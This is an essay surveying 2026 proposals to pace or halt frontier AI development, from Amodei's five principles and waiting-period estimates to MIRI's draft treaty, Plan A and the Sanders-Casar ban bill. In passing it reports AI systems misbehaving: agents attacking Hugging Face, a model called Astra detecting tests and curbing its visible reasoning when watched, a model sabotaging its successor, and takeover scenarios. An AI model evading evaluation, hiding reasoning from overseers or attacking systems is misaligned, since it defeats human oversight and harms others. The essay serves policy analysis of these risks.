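Most of the rules that Congress and the AI companies discussed in 2026 would let developers improve their models as fast as they could, provided they tested them and reported the results. Pacing would limit how fast the models improve. Employees of the AI companies requested it in July, and by the end of November Amodei had turned the idea into principles for a law. Few of his critics in the safety movement object to slowing down. Some say his limits would gain only months for work that needs years. Others think slowing down is the wrong response because nobody can locate the danger.

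### From a petition to five principles

The employees' statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, warned that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that models might then improve faster than people could understand or control them. It asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" needed to pace AI development, but it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The statement had 1,224 signatures about a day after publication, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, and later more than 1,300, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*

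Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement, and both their companies endorsed it. By one early count, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind. The low percentages are a reason not to treat the statement as the view of the whole industry, though staff who hadn't signed didn't necessarily disagree with it.

Amodei went further on 12 September, in the first of his two pacing essays. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a network of hijacked computers to take over the entire internet. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic days before the essay appeared and accused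 the leading companies of "gambling with our lives".

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators permanent access to its work, similar to what employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

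Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all supported the general direction, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. Governments were less supportive. Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", and China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back Chinese AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

The second step also faces a legal obstacle. A promise between rivals to develop their products more slowly could break American antitrust law, because a court might treat it as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* finds that existing exemptions offer only partial protection, so companies that wanted to slow down together would still need government help.

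On 30 November, Amodei set out five principles for a law:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they started to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models, and the government could block their training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
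4. A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
5. A company whose models reached certain levels of capability could not continue until its safety and security had improved to match.

The fifth principle closely resembles the conditional pause that Anthropic promised in 2023 and mostly withdrew in February 2026, except that a law would also bind less careful rivals. Amodei also wrote, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes with approval, that complying with the new rules should not protect a company from lawsuits. The principles went well beyond the draft bill Anthropic had shown legislators in October, so Bullock doubted that the company would lobby for them.

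Amodei rejected a pause because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits or wait longer for them, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In September he had explained why he now favored slowing down, though he had seen little sense in it in 2023. He said the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently on their own, so studying their misbehavior would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models could teach researchers a great deal, and that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk if it gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities.

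### What Anthropic did without waiting for a law

Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators in September and reached an agreement with METR in October. Amodei described the company's other main steps in his November essay. Anthropic moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* notes that smaller research projects continued in the meantime, and that Anthropic also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it ran tests.

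Anthropic used the delay mainly for security and alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety work and was moving more than 100 others. It set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

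Anthropic also adopted a version of the waiting period. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research right away. Amodei called the rule an experiment, and The Straits Times reports that the company may lengthen the wait over time.

A skeptical blog post, *Same Song, New Ticker*, asks how anyone outside Anthropic could confirm a delay, since only the company knew the original date. In an October filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. The post accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. Its criticism of the 14-day rule is harder to answer. Much AI research improves both safety and capability, and Anthropic decides for itself how to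 classify each project. Embedded evaluators, whom Amodei described in September as the key to verifying any promise about pacing, could check those decisions. Their access will help outsiders only if they report specifically on the waiting period.

### How much time would a waiting period gain?

Suppose a company takes 60 days to build each generation of models, using the latest model to help with the research. If all work stopped for 14 days after each generation, the cycle would take 74 days, or 23% longer. If a generation took only 20 days, the same pause would make the cycle 70% longer.

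Researchers would keep working with the older model during the wait, though, so they would lose only the extra progress the new model would have added. If research with the older model runs at a fraction *s* of the speed the new model would allow, a 14-day wait adds 14 × (1 − *s*) days to the cycle. The table uses two illustrative values of *s*.

| Normal time per generation | All work stops | Work continues at half speed | Work continues at 80% speed |
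|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 74 days (23% longer) | 67 days (12% longer) | 62.8 days (5% longer) |
| 20 days | 34 days (70% longer) | 27 days (35% longer) | 22.8 days (14% longer) |

The wait therefore matters most when AI research is moving fastest, because model generations are short and each model is much more useful than the one before. If progress stays gradual, the wait is only a small burden on a company, so people who doubt that rapid self-improvement will happen have little reason to oppose the rule.

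A waiting period also limits how many times a year one model can help build the next. Even if research and training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 rounds a year, a 60-day wait six, and a 90-day wait four. But the rule does not limit how much more capable each model may be than the last.

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, tested the proposals in a model of how AI might speed up AI research. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports how much each measure would delay AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

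| Measure | Main assumption | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model | About 2 months for automated AI research, 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | The wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks |
| Six-week pretraining delay | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

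These figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on the group's assumptions about a kind of progress nobody has yet observed. Lifland calls the assumption about the 60-to-90-day rule generous. Amodei's version would cover only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so someone would have to define "significantly". A company might also stay below the threshold by making many small improvements.

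Lifland also thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the pretraining delay. Even so, a few days is far less than the headlines about a six-week delay suggested. Amodei called six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. Lifland and Amodei can both be right, since a company can lose much of its lead to a delay that doesn't postpone dangerous AI by much. The delay may still have been worthwhile if it made the next model harder to steal, a benefit Lifland's figure does not measure.

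In a simpler calculation, Häggström assumed that six more generations of Claude would produce an AI that Anthropic could no longer stop, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Six waits of 14 days would then gain 84 days. He meant these assumptions to be generous to Anthropic, and Lifland's estimate of two to four weeks suggests that they were.

### Would months be enough?

Lifland supports the first three of Amodei's principles and likes the waiting period, though he wants a longer one. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years. He does not expect researchers to learn how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence within a year or two, even with help from AI.

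Amodei seems to expect that less time will be enough. Nobody can settle that disagreement in advance, because it depends on how hard the unsolved research turns out to be. But even if he is right, his waiting period would gain only two to five months by Lifland's estimate, well short of the extra year or two he hoped for in September. To reach that target, the agency would have to lengthen the wait a great deal, or the fifth principle would have to hold companies back for much longer than the fourth.

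China limits how long the United States could slow down alone. In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* put the American lead at roughly 4 to 8 months. But it estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. They train their own models on American models' answers and copy or steal American methods.

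ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reached a similar estimate in December. It puts China 6 to 7 months behind, and 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not save effort by following American companies so closely. If American companies limited their computing power or their use of AI in research, they would shrink their lead but probably not lose it. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

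This answers a common objection to pacing but also shows the limits of pacing by one country. One country may have a year or so to slow down, but Lifland thinks many years are necessary. He would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States was serious about a deal. If talks failed, he would resume as slowly as the competition allowed. Amodei also wants cooperation with China, but he said in September that the more ambitious kinds of global agreement were unlikely.

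In the August post, the AI Futures Project used hypothetical figures to illustrate what slowing down alone might achieve. It supposed that AI companies racing at full speed would run a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that strict American pacing could cut this to about 40% while keeping the country ahead of China. With three frontier companies, each would then add about 1% of risk a month. The group compared this with the rule for passenger aircraft, which allows at most one chance in a billion of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. The same people can therefore support pacing and call it inadequate, because on these figures it would cut the risk of takeover by nearly half but leave it far above what is allowed in aviation.

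### Who would decide that a model is safe enough?

Amodei's fifth principle would let a company continue once its safeguards matched its models' capabilities, so someone would have to judge whether they did. The usual method is a safety case, a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough to train or use. Westover and Sheffield object to this approach on the grounds that nobody can reliably judge a model's future dangers. They published their essay, *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, on the same day as Amodei's principles, and Common Dreams quotes their warning of "a sort of safety-washing".

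A recent case supports these groups. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks because its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Testers then found that Astra recognized about half the time that it was being tested. When told that someone was reading its written reasoning, it wrote much less. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

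The testers in that case noticed that their methods had failed but lacked the power to act on it. A law could require regulators to refuse approval when testers cannot tell whether a model is safe. Safety-case pacing would then come close to a pause, since for now that might be true of every leading model. Westover and Sheffield's argument is strongest against a regulator that approves models when in doubt, and it is reasonable to expect that kind of regulator given the weak enforcement powers in the bills and drafts of 2026. Lifland takes a middle position. He expects disputes over individual models but still wants the government to be able to block a model, because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risk against their own profits.

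In August, Westover and Sheffield's colleagues at the AI Futures Project had viewed safety cases more favorably. They called a well-run limit on assessed risk their best guess at the ideal system. It would reward a company for making AI safer, such as by withdrawing a model that had tried to sabotage its successor or choosing a less efficient design that people could understand. They also warned that companies would pressure the assessors, and that a hostile government could use a subjective judgment to punish a company it disliked. A poor version might also crowd out simpler rules that are harder to cheat.

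Those simpler rules limit what an auditor can count. Under one proposal in the August post, a company would have to use at least 70% of its computing power to run existing models for customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Because auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, the company would have to publish the results and most of the code. A company that used the safety share to improve its models would then be giving its rivals the results of work it had paid for.

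Another proposal would let companies use a model for AI research only if they had finished training it at least nine months earlier. That is a much longer version of Amodei's waiting period. The public could also use a model before companies used it to build its successors, which would give people outside the companies more time to notice problems.

Limiting computing power by a fixed percentage gains most of the extra time early, while models are still fairly weak. Time is more valuable later, when a mistake could be irreversible and models can do more of the safety research. Human researchers would also keep finding ways to get more out of the same computers. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests limits that officials can tighten or loosen as they learn more. One version combines a fixed cap on the total computing power used for research with a tax that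 rises as a company approaches the cap. The cap is for dangers that could appear suddenly, such as loss of control, and the tax is for harms that grow gradually.

The choice between thresholds and caps on computing power depends partly on whom one distrusts. A cap treats all frontier companies alike, so an administration could not easily use it against one company. That should matter to Anthropic, which had reason in 2026 to fear being targeted in this way. Yet Amodei puts more hope in thresholds than in caps in his essay, which is one of Lifland's main disagreements with it.

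### Critics who want more than a speed limit

Andrew Yoon of CivAI objected that nothing in Amodei's plan "would stop AI progress from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". That is too strong if the fifth principle works as intended, because an agency could then stop a company at a threshold. The objection is a fair criticism of the waiting period, which limits the number of rounds of self-improvement but not the size of each gain. Today's pace is already high. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress is roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR saw no obvious bottleneck ahead, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

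Häggström compares AI development to driving in fog near a cliff. Slowing down would not satisfy him, because he thinks nobody knows how many generations of AI remain before one escapes control. He also objects that Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days but will adopt only 14 without a guarantee that rivals will match the longer wait. In his view, someone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever others do.

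Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that companies reason otherwise because each can slow only itself, so a company that pauses alone could lose its place without making the world safer. This argument is weaker against a modest delay than against a full stop. Anthropic could withstand a six-week delay, which suggests that it could wait more than 14 days.

MIRI's Nate Soares criticized the employees' statement in July, before Amodei had written either essay. He thought it decent by the standards of 2024 but said it still played down the danger. The employees began by saying that a better future "is not guaranteed". Soares replied that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapse, officials would close it at once, and nobody would start by praising how it helped commuters. He welcomed the admission that society might need more time, but he doubted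 that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the employees wanted time for, could contain a machine that was improving itself toward superintelligence.

That criticism also applies to the November principles, most of which call for oversight. They are weaker than PauseAI's treaty, which would make companies guarantee safety first. Amodei would let training proceed unless the government found the risk unacceptable. The principles also lack the requirements for scientific consensus and public support in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement.

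The institute also has a stake in Amodei's account of the past, because in its 2023 letter it proposed the six-month pause he thinks made little sense. He may be right that researchers could have learned little from the models of that time, but governments could have used those months to build an agency or work out how to verify an agreement. Three years later, the employees complained in their statement that the world still lacked such tools.

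Paul Christiano, who defended scaling policies in 2023, has shifted the most. According to Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he warned in late 2026 that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were in much better shape. Because he had been one of the more cautious defenders of gradual measures, his change of mind is harder to dismiss than criticism from groups that always wanted a halt.

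### The case for pacing

Supporters of pacing can favor a slowdown without believing that 14 days, or even 90, will be enough. Their case depends on how useful the extra time would be and how the slowdown could grow. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which an Anthropic employee wrote in a personal capacity, starts from the point that safety research takes time, so developers need some way to hold capabilities back until it is done. One person whom Mowshowitz quotes used to think a short delay was pointless, but changed his mind after seeing how much AI agents had sped up the best alignment researchers he knew. He now thinks six extra months might determine the outcome.

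A pause also has to come at the right moment, and nobody knows when that is. If it comes too early, researchers spend it studying models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones. The AI Futures Project, which favors an international deal, also warns that unused computers could pile up during an agreement, and that AI could then advance extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. An adjustable speed limit avoids some of these problems, because development continues and officials can tighten the limit as evidence of danger grows. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, wants thresholds set in advance for the riskiest kinds of automated research. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move people and computers to other work, such as building applications for existing models.

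Racing does not clearly protect the American lead either. Companies cannot yet keep a determined foreign government from stealing their models, so if one of them built a superhuman AI first, China might soon have it too. Slowing down while improving security could leave the United States further ahead when its lead matters most. Because Chinese companies learn from American models, an American slowdown would also slow them.

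Finally, pacing would create things that a stricter policy, such as a pause, would need, including evaluators inside the companies, a way to check what a model was used for, and an agency with the power to say no. Lifland values the 14-day wait partly as practice, even though he expects it to gain only a few weeks. Once a waiting period is law, an agency could extend it from 60 days to 300 without another act of Congress. No government has offered the safety movement a pause, and Trump has already refused a slowdown, so the realistic alternative to modest pacing in 2027 may be no pacing.

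This argument depends on someone tightening the limits. Anthropic's scaling policy was also supposed to become stricter as models became more capable, but the company loosened it as the difficult levels approached. A law would be harder to abandon than a company policy, but officials would face the same pressure from competition with China that companies felt from one another. Opinions can also change faster than laws. In August, the AI Futures Project's members still disagreed about whether aggressive pacing should begin immediately, though all of them wanted a moderate trial. By 1 December, Lifland was calling for a pause as soon as possible.

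## What do the critics want instead, and could it work?

Groups that find speed limits inadequate have published alternatives, ranging from a one-sentence statement to a draft treaty that would regulate clusters as small as 17 computer chips. All of them would stop some AI development before anyone had shown a particular model to be dangerous. The main doubts are whether the United States and China would both comply, whether inspectors could detect cheating, and whether better algorithms would soon make the limits useless.

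### From a six-month pause to a conditional ban

More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). A fixed-length pause can end before anyone has learned how to make the next system safe.

The institute's October 2025 statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signers as far apart politically as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser.

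The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or how governments would enforce the prohibition. This vagueness probably helped it attract such a wide range of signers. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures.

The institute also published a poll in which 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the current unregulated development. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because someone can reject unregulated development and still want regulated companies to build it first.

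### MIRI's draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty to put such a prohibition into practice. The United States and China would lead the coalition, and either could veto decisions by the technical body that ran it day to day. The treaty would limit AI training according to the number of calculations each run uses.

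| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² calculations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | The developer reports its code and data in advance, uses only approved methods, and needs written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars |

These limits are very strict. The FRONTIER Act would not require a report until a company had used 10²⁶ calculations, a hundred times the level at which the treaty bans training. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the treaty's limit by mid-2025. People could keep using those models but could not train them further with more than 10²³ calculations.

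To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each country would move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into facilities open to inspectors. The H100 is an Nvidia chip for AI work, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A smaller, unmonitored cluster would need about two years to reach the banned level. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory onward.

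The treaty would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors could interview researchers, and whistleblowers could get asylum abroad. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, others would normally start with sanctions. As a last resort they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centers by military force.

The halt might last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it once alignment researchers have a record of solving problems over many years and agree that their methods work. They concede that neither the US nor the Chinese government is ready to sign, so they also describe smaller steps, starting with transparency between governments.

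### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, describes a slower route to superintelligence that the group calls Plan A. The group's researchers think people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The document is a year-by-year story in which the American government makes good decisions and other countries behave as they plausibly would.

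Scott Alexander, who wrote some of Plan A, explains its central deal in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would put nearly all AI chips in data centers that both can audit, then set a ceiling on how capable AI may become and raise it together. In the mid-2030s, they would stop at AI about as capable as the best human experts, keep it in guarded data centers, and use it to work on alignment. They would allow superintelligence only when they were very confident that it would be safe, which happens in 2040 in the story.

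In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, gives four principles for the deal. Governments should buy time, make companies publish how they train their models, spread AI widely enough that no small group controls it, and keep the progress reversible. The last principle means that if the deal collapsed, the countries would destroy the data centers they had built under it. Otherwise they would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power as before.

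### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 would permanently ban superintelligence. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules and could review models.

According to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, an AI would count as superintelligence if it either exceeded human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government.

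The department would monitor frontier models at every stage and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Someone who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, which Sanders and Casar compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. A company could face the "corporate death penalty", which means canceling its charter and forcing it to dissolve, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

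Once the pause ended, companies would need federal approval before deploying advanced AI. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports that employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican Congress.

### How these differ from the companies' proposals

| Proposal | What it would stop | What would end the restriction |
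|---|---|---|
| Letter of 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Six months passing |
| Statement of 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus and public support |
| MIRI's treaty | Large training runs and research toward superintelligence | A long record of success in alignment, among other conditions |
| Plan A | Development above a shared, rising ceiling | Very high confidence in alignment |
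| Sanders and Casar's bill | Superintelligence permanently, and other advanced development for now | New federal rules, for the pause only |

Unlike the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June 2026, the proposals in the table would limit what companies can build as well as what they release. These limits would apply even to a company whose models had passed every test, whereas the conditional pauses of 2023 took effect only after a test had found danger. The limits are also meant to cover every country. The Sanders and Casar bill could bind only people and companies subject to American law, but it would make an international ban the official goal of American policy.

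Amodei's November principles come closer, since they would let the government block training, but only after it had judged a particular model too risky.

### Would China or another country carry on?

James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, objected that a halt would hand "an enormous advantage to China". He pointed to the Chinese technology company Alibaba, which plans to invest more than $53 billion as it works toward superintelligence.

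This is a good objection to an indefinite American halt without China. Scher and colleagues estimate that such a halt might gain only about six months, and the more hopeful estimates from 2026 are close to a year. The objection is weaker against the treaty or Plan A, which would bind both countries. Alexander thinks China might agree because it shares many of America's worries and, being behind, would benefit from an agreement that kept the two countries level. By the same reasoning, the United States is harder to persuade because it is ahead, and Trump has already refused to slow down.

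Roussel and colleagues used game theory to ask when a halt would serve a country's own interest. In their model, two countries each choose to race or to pause. A racing country is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which would harm both countries equally. A mutual pause is stable if neither country would gain by cheating. The country that is behind has more to gain, so the main condition concerns that country:

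C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − s)/σ)] × P − 1

- *C* is the harm from losing control, where winning safely is worth 1.
- *W* is how much the winner gains over the loser, from 0 to 1.
- *s* is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, which is 0.85 here.
- *σ* is the uncertainty about how much capability it takes to build superintelligence.
- *P* is the chance that the leading country would win if both paused.

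The trailing country will keep to the pause if the harm from a disaster outweighs what it would gain from better odds of winning. If the countries are equally capable (*P* = 0.5), the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and uncertainty is low (*σ* = 0.1), the pause is stable when losing control would be at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If the leader is instead almost certain to win, the threshold rises to 4.2. Anyone who takes the risk of extinction seriously would probably consider losing control at least that bad.

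The countries might still race. If the countries are equal, a mutual race is also stable until the harm reaches about 8.9, because a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing too. Between 1.6 and 8.9, the outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to stop, so inspections matter as much as fear of the technology.

The model also understates what a country would give up under a real halt. When both countries pause in the model, one of them still builds superintelligence, but does so safely. A country that pauses while an equal rival races still wins 18% of the time, whereas a country that had stopped under MIRI's treaty would have no chance of winning. If the 18% were changed to zero, a country that expected its rival to race would always do better to race as well, however terrible the disaster, because the rival would be imposing the same 15% risk anyway.

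A country that feared the result enough would still expect to be worse off if it cheated on a real halt. If nobody gains or loses anything during the halt, a country that is sure to win by cheating has an 85% chance of gaining 1 and a 15% chance of losing *C*. Cheating leaves it worse off on average when *C* is more than about 5.7.

Whether the critics' proposals could work therefore depends on what governments believe about the danger. Roussel and colleagues think concern is rising, but the government actions they describe date from 2023 and 2024, before Trump called an AI takeover a hoax. Anthony Aguirre, one of Roussel's co-authors, runs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for prohibition.

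Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China stopped, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years. They propose attracting other countries with access to supervised chips and putting pressure on those that refuse. The precedent they rely on most, the nuclear nonproliferation treaty, has 191 members and probably kept the number of nuclear states down. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons, and MIRI believes that even one superintelligence could kill everyone.

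### Could inspectors find a secret project?

AI chips are easier to control than most dangerous goods because so few companies can make them. Nvidia designs the great majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to print them. The largest data centers are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity.

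The treaty would be much better at preventing a secret frontier project than at enforcing its own lowest limits, because small clusters of chips are harder to detect. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with about 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. At the speeds they assume, 1,000 hidden chips could complete a banned training run in about 12 days but would need more than three years to reach 10²⁶ calculations.

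The AI Futures Project accepts that governments would miss some chips. It estimates that they could locate 98.5% of all chips, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo puts the initial cost of the monitoring equipment at under $10 billion. Alexander says the technology could be ready in one or two years, but it doesn't exist yet. Until it does, inspectors would have to stay at the data centers or make sure the chips were switched off.

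Inspectors must also be able to tell what chips are being used for. Training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished one, so linking chips with slow cables could prevent training while still letting people run existing models. This was a good plan in 2025, when Scher and colleagues judged that existing models could not do much on their own to advance superintelligence. But by late 2026, AI was roughly doubling the speed of Anthropic's progress. The treaty they proposed is now harder to enforce than it would have been in 2025, because inspectors would also have to check what people use finished models for. Scher and colleagues warned that this monitoring could become far more expensive or impossible as models improved.

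### Would better algorithms defeat the limits?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed falls to a third every year. At that rate, in a little over four years a training run at the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ calculations would match one that uses 10²⁶ today. A single discovery can bring a larger drop. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the required computing about sevenfold.

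This is why the treaty restricts research as well as chips. Officials could also lower the limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China approved it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical, so governments could keep track of many of them. They admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might still develop a completely different kind of AI unnoticed.

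Plan A is also meant to slow work on algorithms, but the AI Futures Project doubts that any limit can last indefinitely. This is one reason it wants to finish the alignment work within a decade or two. Critics discussing the plan online thought it should also stop researchers from sharing discoveries. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to this if there was enough political support, but said secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

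### Can a law define superintelligence?

The sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act changed their definition within three weeks. In their summary of 3 September, the ban covered AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. Read literally, that might have outlawed models already on sale. The version they introduced covers only AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. This is narrower, but how much it covers depends heavily on whether AI is compared with an average person or the best expert in each field, which the sponsors do not specify in their summary.

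Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets the part of the definition about disempowering humanity. MIRI's treaty defines superintelligence in a similar way, as AI able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction. But inspectors would only have to count calculations and check which methods a developer used, not apply that definition, because the treaty presumes that anyone who breaks its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence.

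Legislators often ban a measurable step toward a danger when the danger is hard to measure, so the difficulty of defining superintelligence doesn't rule out a ban. But such limits would stop some harmless projects and might miss a dangerous one that needed little computing power. The Sanders and Casar bill leaves much of the work of setting limits to the new department. Casar also says the bill would immediately halt work on certain abilities, such as developing biochemical weapons or creating new AI without humans. These abilities are easier to test for than superintelligence.

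### What would people give up?

Amodei rejected a pause partly because people would lose AI's benefits or get them later. Advocates of a halt reply that most of those benefits do not require superintelligence. MIRI's treaty would permit AI for uses such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, and people could keep using existing general models. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI never improved again, today's models would change the world over the next 20 years as much as the internet did.

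Plan A would give up less, because it allows AI to reach the level of top experts. Plan A projects economic growth of about 85% a year in the early 2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. Both the growth figure and the benefit it is supposed to show are speculative.

MIRI's treaty would have a drawback, as Scher and colleagues admit. General models have driven much of AI's recent progress in science and mathematics, and a halt would freeze them. Whether that is worth it depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would allow about 600 million deaths. A 10% chance of killing everyone alive today amounts to about 800 million expected deaths, before counting future generations, so a delay that removed the risk would still be worth it. At 1%, the figure is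 80 million, and on the same assumptions a ten-year delay would allow far more deaths than it prevented.

Alexander points out that the longer the world delays advanced AI, the longer it faces the risks of nuclear war and engineered pandemics without AI's help. He thinks this favors a halt of decades at most.

### Who would hold the power?

MIRI's treaty would give the American and Chinese governments great power over everyone else's AI. They would track chips and researchers, and no other country would have a veto unless those two admitted it to the governing council. Any member could also attack another country's data centers on "credible evidence" of a violation, without first getting the council's approval. A mistaken or dishonest accusation could start a war. The treaty does require attacks to be proportionate, and it forbids using them to seize territory or change a government, but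 an attacker might ignore those limits.

Banning research would also be difficult in a free country. The closest American precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when private citizens discovered it. No court has definitively ruled on whether that rule is constitutional.

Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more dangerous, because if a private company builds a superintelligence that obeys it, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects superintelligence soon, but it will not persuade people who think it is far off, since they would see only the new government powers.

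Plan A tries to limit this danger by having each country regulate its own companies while others verify the results, and by making companies publish their research. But the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how governments would see all the computing, yet gives them no procedure for making decisions. That seems a serious gap, since the two governments would have to agree repeatedly on how far to raise the ceiling.

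### Where advocates of a halt disagree

Whether a ban should be permanent makes little practical difference for now, because companies would have to stop either way. It would matter if scientists ever said they had solved alignment. Governments could then let development resume under the Future of Life Institute's statement if the public agreed, but under the Sanders and Casar bill, Congress would have to repeal the ban.

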